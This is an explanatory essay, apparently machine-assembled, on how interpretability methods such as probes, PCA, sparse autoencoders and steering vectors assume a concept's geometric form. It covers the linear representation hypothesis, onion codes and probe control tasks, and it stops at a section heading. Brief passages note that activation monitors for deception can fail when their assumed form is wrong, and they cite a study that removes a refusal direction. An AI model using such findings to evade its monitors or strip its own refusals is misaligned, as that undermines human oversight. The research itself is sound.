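# Errors from assumed concept structure in interpretability methods

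## How interpretability methods read concepts from activations, and where they assume a form

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers and then into an output. Much of interpretability involves finding human concepts in those lists, such as the sentiment of a film review, the month a text mentions or the size of a number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that remains recognisable across contexts. This definition does not specify what shape a concept takes inside the network. There is no accepted theory of that shape, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, and the candidates include a single direction, a curved surface and a hierarchy.

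Most methods assume a concept's form in advance. Fitting a straight line to data produces a straight line whatever the data look like, and the same is true of any method that always outputs a direction, a set of categories or a loop. Developers use such results to monitor a model's internal state for signs of deception, or to change its behaviour by editing that state. A monitor or edit based on the wrong form fails wherever that form doesn't match the concept, though it may appear to work until then.

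### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called the activation, or representation. In current models d runs to thousands, so each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The form of a concept is the way such points are arranged in that space.

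At the last layer the model turns the activation into a prediction. It holds one vector for every token it can output, the token's unembedding vector, and multiplies this entry by entry with the final activation and adds up the products. The sum is the token's score. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the whole step as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)),

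where x is the text so far, y a possible next token, emb(x) the final activation, and softmax a function that converts scores into probabilities. The form on offer here is a direction: a token's score rises steadily as the activation moves along its unembedding vector. A popular technique, the logit lens, applies the same step to earlier layers, although those layers may organise information quite differently from the last one.

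A probe is a small model that predicts a labelled property from activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from reviews labelled positive or negative and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label from the activation h. This linear probe represents each property, or each class, as one direction, so it cannot follow curved arrangements of activations. Probes with extra layers can, but they can also compute the property themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

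Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The components are always straight and mutually perpendicular, but a loop or a curve can still appear when a researcher plots the activations on two or three of them, if it accounts for much of the variance. The researcher judges by eye whether the plot shows one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that PCA misses loops and curves that don't account for much of the variance.

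A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a list of directions, usually several times d in number, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. It approximates the activation h as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of z. Each entry stands for a candidate concept that is either off or on to some degree along one fixed direction.

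Steering adds a vector v to an activation h while the model runs, changing it to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. This assumes that the same straight displacement works from every starting point. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a case where that assumption fails. The researchers trained a small model to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley, and found that the activations for the car's positions lay along a curve. When they moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. Straight paths between two positions crossed regions where the predicted image was garbled, and some crossed the curve at a third position, making the car jump there.

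### Lines, clusters, trees and loops

Suppose a researcher takes one activation for each value of a concept and plots them as points. In a linear structure, the points fall in order along a straight line, as "small", "medium" and "large" might. In a categorical structure, they form unordered clusters about equally far from each other, so three categories sit at the corners of a triangle and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. A hierarchical structure has clusters within clusters. "Dog" lies near "cat" and "sparrow" near "eagle", the mammals lie further from the birds, and all the animals lie further still from the tools. In a cyclic structure, the points form a closed loop, so the last value is next to the first. When researchers treat the points in between as values of the concept too, they call the curve or surface a representation manifold.

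Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, makes the choice among forms explicit. The researcher writes down how far apart each pair of values would lie under a given form. The method then looks for the linear projection of the activations whose distances best match, and scores the mismatch on points it has not seen. With the twelve months placed at 0, 1/12, and so on up to 11/12 of a year, and δ for the difference between two of them, their formulas give these distances:

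| Form | Distance | January to July | January to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | \|δ\| | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Cyclic | 2 sin(π min(\|δ\|, 1 − \|δ\|)) | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Categorical | 1 for any two different months | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The projection can adjust for overall scale, so the comparison depends on the relative distances between pairs. January and December are the most distant pair on the line but are adjacent on the loop.

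A search of this kind returns the best form on its list. Tiblias and colleagues listed seven forms, including lines, half circles, loops and clusters, but no tree, so their search could not have returned one. Cognitive scientists had earlier met the same limit in models of how people organise knowledge. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2018) notes that previous work considered only forms supplied in advance, such as trees, rings, chains and grids. Scores for different forms are also often close together, and a small lead can mean little, so Tiblias and colleagues added significance tests over repeated splits of the data.

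They sort their forms by "topology", a word that researchers in this field use loosely. In mathematics, topology studies the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching. Whether points form a line, a loop, a tree or separate clusters is roughly a topological question, and it is coarser than asking about distances and angles. This scheme counts a half circle as linear because its values progress from one end to the other, even though no single direction in space runs along it. A steering vector that works on a straight line would leave the half circle almost at once. The linear representation hypothesis, whose scope researchers dispute, makes the narrower claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space.

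### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this by taking two random vectors of length 1 and rotating the space so that one points along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. In d dimensions, the squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

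The cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so the angle between them is usually within a degree or two of 90. Intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide because the cosine there is spread evenly between −1 and 1, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates. Nine in ten random pairs in three dimensions have a cosine with an absolute value above 0.1, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 in 2,048 dimensions.

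At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that many more can be nearly perpendicular. Networks may make use of this. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, notes that language models do seem to store certain concepts as nearly perpendicular vectors.

If a researcher computes vectors for "animal", "plant" and "tool" and finds them all nearly perpendicular, arbitrary vectors would have given the same result. *Epistemology of Generative AI* overstates the case when it describes nearly perpendicular representations as "semantically independent by default", because the angle follows from the geometry and isn't evidence about meaning. Lee and colleagues report that the near-perpendicularity of random vectors weakened earlier claims about perpendicular concept vectors. They also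 report that whitening, which rescales the space to even out its variance, can bring random vectors even closer to right angles. The figure of 1/√d for the typical cosine similarity between random vectors assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Activations may be concentrated in part of it, so a fair comparison puts random or shuffled data through the same processing as the real data.

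### Artefact, inheritance and distortion

A method artefact is structure that the analysis itself produces. If a clustering program is told to find four clusters in a thousand points scattered evenly over a square, it will return four, and a person who reads through the members of each can probably name it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that this happened in topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by theme, where labels imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters. Researchers can test for an artefact with a control, or null model, which is a comparison case built to lack the claimed structure. If the method reports the structure there too, its original report is not evidence that the structure exists.

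Inherited structure passes that test because it is present in the activations, but simple statistics of the training text explain it. For example, a table can record how often each pair of months appears close together in text. If the count depends only on the number of months between them and falls as the gap grows, PCA on the table's rows places the twelve months on a circle, without any neural network. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such pair counts alone. They also found that the predicted shapes match those inside large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. Any mistake is in the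 explanation. A researcher may see the circle and credit the network with a mechanism for reasoning about the calendar, when pair counts are enough to produce the circle. The network may still have such a mechanism, but the circle alone is not evidence for it.

Distortion occurs when a method captures real structure in the wrong form because it can output only one form. For example, if the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle and a linear probe is fitted to the month number, 1 to 12, the best fit explains 63 per cent of the variance in month number, a correlation of 0.79. This could be mistaken for a good "time of year" direction. But the probe outputs 5.5 for both January and June and 7.5 for both July and December, because one straight axis cannot preserve the months' full order around the circle.

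*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover a curved concept with many small, partly redundant features, each tied to one stretch of the curve. Goodfire shows this with a curve of words that rhyme, more or less closely, with "-ore". The SAE spread the curve over 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history, so a reader would be unlikely to guess from the labels that the concept was rhyme.

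### Whether the network uses the structure

Even structure that withstands all of these objections may play no part in what the network does. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate: that a property can be read from the activations (formation), and that the network's later computation depends on it in that form (use). A probe tests only formation, since an activation can carry leftovers from earlier steps that no later step uses. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes accordingly.

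Some interventions show more about a concept's form than others. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces where they had found lines, loops and clusters, and the models got worse at answering questions about dates and times. Equal noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models depend on something in those subspaces, but it doesn't show that they depend on the shapes, because the same noise would also ruin a computation that used a single straight direction within the subspace.

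In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, for the larger of two numbers. Plots of the activations on principal components showed the numbers along a curve. But the researchers could control the comparison by replacing only the activation's component along a single direction with the one from another run. In their example of a successful swap, they take the component from a run on 60 and 10 and put it into a run on 3 and 10. The model then answers 3, because it now treats the first number as the larger. Later in its computation, the model adds the two numbers' directions together, and moving the activations within the resulting two-dimensional plane changes its answers predictably.

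The curve had therefore formed, but the comparison relied largely on a straight line. Hindupur and colleagues limit this result to the comparison task and say that other tasks, such as addition, may use the curve itself. Negative results need similar caution. Barez and colleagues warn that if a researcher erases a property from the activations and the model's behaviour stays the same, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

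## What it means to say that a concept is represented linearly

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of a 2013 observation about word embeddings. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Adding roughly the same vector therefore turns several masculine words into their feminine counterparts. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues with a broader hypothesis, that all of a language model's information about a concept, such as grammatical number, lies in one flat subspace of its activation space.

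The current wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They call a representation linear if each feature (a property of the input that the network encodes) corresponds to a direction in activation space. When features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present to degrees x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in the same form. Lee and colleagues found that five papers had used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022, some of them about other subjects, and that 612 had used it by December 2025.

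Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflates two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that features that occur together add up and a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim deeper, because most interpretability methods could work with multidimensional features but not with features that don't add up. On this reading, weekdays arranged in a circle can still be a linear representation.

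### Some features or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear, particularly if researchers search with methods that can find only directions.

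Some safety proposals depend on the strong form. One is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe, but such a list would omit anything the model doesn't store as a direction. Smith also questions whether a network needs an explicit representation of everything it has learned. A chess program must respect the rule that knights move in an L-shape, but it could do so through many small computations, with no activation that stands for the rule and so no representation that could be linear or curved.

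### A shared displacement, a probe and a steering vector

Even for a single concept, "linear" has several meanings. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch recalls setting out to learn whether the hypothesis was true and soon having to ask what it meant. With Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe, Veitch separated three senses, which the change from male to female illustrates:

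- **Subspace:** the differences "queen" − "king", "woman" − "man" and so on all lie along one direction, v.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- **Intervention:** adding a multiple of v to an activation changes the concept in the model's output.

The intervention sense requires that adding v leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged, a condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. A vector that turns "king" into "queen" but also switches the text into French would not meet this condition.

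Park, Choe and Veitch connect the three senses at the model's last layer, with the help of a specially chosen way of measuring angles, the causal inner product. Part of the connection follows from the architecture alone. In the softmax formula for the next token, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities does not depend on the other tokens, which leaves

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = emb(x)ᵀ(unemb("queen") − unemb("king")).

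The difference between the model's logits for "queen" and "king" is therefore an exactly linear function of the final activation. The same is true of any two tokens, such as "king" and "spoon", even in an untrained model with this output layer. Different word pairs for the same concept also have nearly the same difference vector, which is an empirical finding that the formula does not guarantee.

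A second connection is purely arithmetic. If a researcher adds αv to an activation h, the dot product of the activation with v rises by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This holds for every vector, including a random one. To show that a steering vector works, a researcher therefore has to measure its effect on the model's output rather than on a probe along the same vector.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe vectors and steering vectors are also different kinds of object. Both are lists of d numbers, so researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. Suppose that both are (1, 1) in two dimensions, and we change coordinates by doubling every activation's first coordinate. The steering vector is a displacement between activations, so it becomes (2, 1). The probe has to give the same readings as before,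 so its first weight halves and it becomes (0.5, 1). The two vectors were identical and are now 37 degrees apart, although the concept has not changed. Any claim about the angle between them therefore depends on a choice of coordinates or of a way to measure angles.

Yao and colleagues find a related shift in a well-known study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who computed one difference vector between two sets of activations. The effect of adding this vector to an activation depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, while the effect of removing the activation's component along the vector depends only on the vector's direction. Both edits changed the model's behaviour, and the study reported them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either one supports.

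### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis, as most papers use it, isn't scientific because no observation could refute it. They note that the weak form covers only "some" concepts, so if a concept turns out to be curved, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of them. A single solid example is also enough to make the weak form true. It is better described as an established statement that linear features exist, and it gives no guidance about the next concept a researcher wants to study.

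Lee and colleagues' next premise is that a linear result for one concept doesn't carry over to another, even one with the same name. Park, Choe and Veitch studied gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias through sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question", so a result for one is not a result for the other. Nor does a result for one model carry over to its successor, which has different activations. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

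It must also say whether it concerns formation or use. Their definition treats these separately, since a network can also depend on a property that no linear probe can read. Let y(x) be the correct value of the feature for input x, and emb(x) the activation at the chosen layer. The feature is linearly represented over a dataset D if there are weights W and an offset b such that

E[loss(W emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

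where E is the average over inputs drawn from D, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will accept. If a wrong classification costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires 95 per cent accuracy. For use, a specified intervention on this representation must change the output in the way that a change in the feature should.

The definition makes claims checkable, but the result depends on the researcher's choice of ε and label format. A loose ε lets weak structure pass, and some properties pass even in random networks. If the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle, no linear function can recover their numbers from 1 to 7. But a linear classifier that treats them as seven categories can identify every day correctly, because it can score each day along that day's own direction and pick the highest score. With category labels, the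 definition would therefore count the weekdays as linearly represented, although the survey lists their circle as a counterexample to the hypothesis.

Much research assumes the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list 38 papers that use it as a premise for their method, for example to justify linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. They list 20 that examine it empirically: 11 with supporting examples, six with counterexamples, two with statistical tests and one on the conditions under which it holds. Two papers appear on both lists. If the hypothesis fails for a given model, layer and feature, the observations in the 38 papers still stand, but there is less reason to choose a linear method and less assurance that a non-linear one wouldn't have found more.

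Developers of sparse autoencoders often check that the learned directions are numerous and nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use an example from image models to argue that these conditions are at most necessary for the hypothesis, because the directions can meet all of them without any matching a concept that a person would recognise.

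### Othello stones and word analogies

Two cases in the survey show that a linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the feature and the dataset. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on records of Othello, a board game in which black and white take turns placing stones. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to classify stones as black or white, but the probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of the network's seven layers.

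Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", so the two sets of labels carry the same information. But a black stone is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. If the network places "mine" and "yours" at opposite ends of a direction, black stones switch ends after every move, and no fixed direction separates black from white on both players' turns. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, ownership counts as linearly represented in this network, but colour does not.

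A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. But a researcher who is free to redefine the feature can make almost any failed probe succeed. Defining the feature as whatever the probe outputs, for example, would guarantee a perfect fit. The Othello relabelling is much more constrained because it follows from the rules of the game and applies in the same way to every square and move.

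Results on the word analogies that began this research depend heavily on the test set. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the standard method computes emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c) and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent on earlier analogy tests, but below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger test set from 2016. A shared displacement works for some relations between words and fails for many others, so a score on one collection of analogies is weak evidence about word relations in general.

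The proofs that Lee and colleagues review, including Park, Choe and Veitch's, apply only to the last layer, where the softmax acts directly on the activation. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. One study of traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem. Until someone explains it, researchers can't cite the last-layer proofs to justify a linear method in the middle layers.

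### Onion codes in recurrent networks

The clearest counterexample to the strong form comes from small networks trained on a simple task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector, the hidden state. By the end of the input, that vector had to hold everything needed to repeat the symbols.

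The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they searched for the best division of the hidden state into subspaces, then replaced the values in some subspaces with those from another sequence. If the division is right, the network should repeat the original sequence with exactly those positions changed. They next tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Both divisions worked in large networks but failed in the smallest.

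The smallest networks instead gave each symbol one direction and encoded its position by scale. The hidden state is roughly s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + …, where e gives a symbol's direction and the scales s₁, s₂, … shrink quickly. The number 347 similarly combines three digits by scaling them by 100, 10 and 1. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it as the next input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the next symbol with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. They tested it by replacing symbols in the hidden state, adding the new symbol's vector minus the old one's, scaled for the chosen position. The table shows the share of successful edits by the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

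| Assumed form | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The onion edits also succeed in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Other evidence supports that conclusion for the small networks. The subspace search found linear structure in networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as input, so the method can work at that scale. Fixing the parameters that let the scale vary properly with position reduced accuracy in the 64-dimensional networks from 87 to 21 per cent. Linear probes and small multilayer probes also failed to decode the sequence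 from these networks, while a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time decoded it almost perfectly.

How much this weakens the strong form depends on its wording. Lee and colleagues claim it for all features, so one counterexample refutes it, while Smith claims it only for the "vast majority", which allows a few exceptions. The onion code also suits only sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers. They suspect that it could appear there, because large language models also have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions.

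### Linear storage and linear readability

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that features can be stored linearly without being linearly readable. They call storage linear if the activation is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Reading is linear if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is always within a small error of zᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that if a layer stores a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can easily read it in a single step.

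A feature can be represented by a vector even if no linear probe can read its value exactly. Suppose three features have representation vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is active at a time. The vectors add up to zero, so a linear probe's outputs on them must too. A probe for the first feature should output 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so at least one output is off by at least a third. A non-linear decoder can recover all three features exactly, because the activation always lies on one of three separate rays.

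In this example, a threshold would be enough to tell which feature is active, but Garg and colleagues show that thresholds don't help much in general. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. Earlier results on recovering sparse signals show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for a non-linear decoder. For a linear decoder, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for a non-linear decoder but nearly quadruples them for a linear one. These results cover every possible combination of active features, so a network whose features rarely interfere might need fewer dimensions.

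The number of linearly readable features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their geometry may differ from what researchers expect. Accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors themselves can be almost parallel. Suppose the vectors cᵢ, p and q all have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each feature has the representation vector aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. If the original vectors are close enough to perpendicular, the probes still read every feature accurately. Garg and colleagues show that this can't happen when all representation and probe vectors have lengths close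 to 1. Without such a limit on length, a good probe vector may be a poor steering vector for the same feature.

The onion code is a counterexample to linear readability but not to linear storage. If "symbol t at position j" is treated as a feature with representation vector sⱼe(t), the idealised hidden state is a sum of such vectors, so the storage is linear. But the vectors for one symbol at two positions are parallel, so no linear probe can respond to one and ignore the other. The code also breaks Olah's rule about scaling, because lengthening a symbol's vector moves the symbol to another position instead of making it stronger.

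### Linearity as an approximation

Many practitioners respond to the counterexamples with a more modest claim. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, accepts that some representations aren't perfectly linear but maintains that many are close enough for practical use. Olah also remarks that imperfect theories can be productive. This is a reasonable defence of using linear methods when users test them on each new task, but their success is weak evidence about how a concept is represented. A smooth network's output changes almost in proportion to a small enough change in its activations, so gentle steering may look linear however the concept is represented, and the differences appear only with larger steps.

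The quality of the linear approximation can also vary widely between concepts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered the open-weight language model Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between opposite answers pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

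Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight direction poorly approximates the model's representation of a behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it, since badly chosen examples of a perfectly linear concept would also produce scattered differences. Developers can still use the correlations to check a steering vector before relying on it. Braun also found that different prompt styles produced steering vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in clearly different directions yet worked about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with each behaviour having a single direction.

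## Probes that learn the task themselves: control tasks and selectivity

Researchers usually cite an accurate linear probe as evidence that a network represents a property linearly. But the probe is also trained, and with enough weights it can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. Since 2019 researchers have tried to measure this by training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy with that on the real ones, but they still disagree about what the comparison shows.

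### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property divides activation space with a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line in a plane. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. The points must be in general position, so that, for example, no three lie on one line in a plane and no four lie on one plane in three dimensions. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 such points.

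Suppose a researcher labels 4,000 prompts true or false and collects their activations from a 4,096-dimensional layer. If the activations are in general position, some hyperplane separates the two groups perfectly, and this would still be true if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence about the network.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the full count by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, n) be the number of labellings of p points in n dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. When a new point arrives, each separable labelling of the old points extends in one way or two. It extends in two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point costs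 one dimension of freedom, so this happens for C(p, n − 1) labellings, and

C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1).

Repeating the step gives C(p, n) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to n − 1]. A probe's offset acts as an extra dimension, so n = d + 1. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a linear probe can't produce are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

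A linear probe with n weights, including the bias, can separate every labelling of up to n points and exactly half the labellings of 2n points. In high dimensions, the separable share drops from nearly all to nearly none around 2n points, so Cover put the capacity of a linear unit at two random points per weight. In the 4,096-dimensional layer, a random labelling of 8,194 prompts still has a 50% chance of being separable.

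Real activations are often not in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that the number of separable labellings cannot exceed Cover's count for the number of dimensions the points span. If the 4,000 activations lay exactly in a 500-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be about 1,000 points, and a coin-toss labelling would almost never be separable. If the activations were only close to such a subspace, the labelling could still be separable, but the probe would need very large weights to exploit the small deviations.

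Researchers therefore test probes on examples kept out of training. No probe can predict random labels for new examples, so accuracy with shuffled labels should fall to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this check for probes that sort activations into three classes according to the evidence a model has been given. The probes score between 69 and 91 per cent with the real labels and average 33.2 per cent with shuffled ones. This is a sound check on the evaluation procedure, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can learn by itself, because shuffled labels contain nothing that carries over to new examples and even the most powerful probe would have scored about 33 per cent.

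### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised random labels that do carry over. They built their control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

1. Take the real task, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or adverb.
2. For every word in the vocabulary, draw one of the same 45 tags at random, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. "Dog" might become an adverb.
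3. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs, in training and test sentences alike, regardless of context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the random tags, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A second real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control task gives each word one of three fixed rules: choose the word itself, the first word or the last word.

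Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. ELMo is now outdated, so the results are useful for understanding how the measure behaves rather than what current models represent. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in the table is the equivalent of a linear probe.

| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
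|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the hidden layer added 0.1 points of real accuracy and 21.6 points of accuracy on random tags, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and real accuracy fell only to 97.2 per cent. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, didn't help. On dependencies, the non-linear probes were clearly more accurate, so some dependency information may be available only to a non-linear probe.

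Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were less selective on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is often enough to predict its part of speech.

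The reversal doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity also rises when words become harder to recognise, and that accounts for the whole gain here. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent, and accuracy on the real tags fell slightly too. The reversal also doesn't hold for dependencies, where the bilinear probe had higher accuracy and selectivity on the first layer.

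*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity through the training of two language models. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity is negative at every stage, because probes can read a word's identity more easily than its place in a sentence's structure. It still rises steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't mean that the property is absent.

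The same study probes for statistics of short word sequences, where selectivity is higher than the real probe's score. The training and test sets share no sequences, so memorization doesn't help the control probe. It does worse than predicting the average, which makes its score negative, and subtracting that score inflates selectivity.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) concludes that control tasks of this kind don't apply when the training and test sets share no words, as in its own study of how models count letters. Separating the words does prevent the probe from succeeding by memorising them. But a linear probe can add, so if the activations encode which letter is at each position, the probe could count the letters itself.

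### Does a probe reveal anything about the network?

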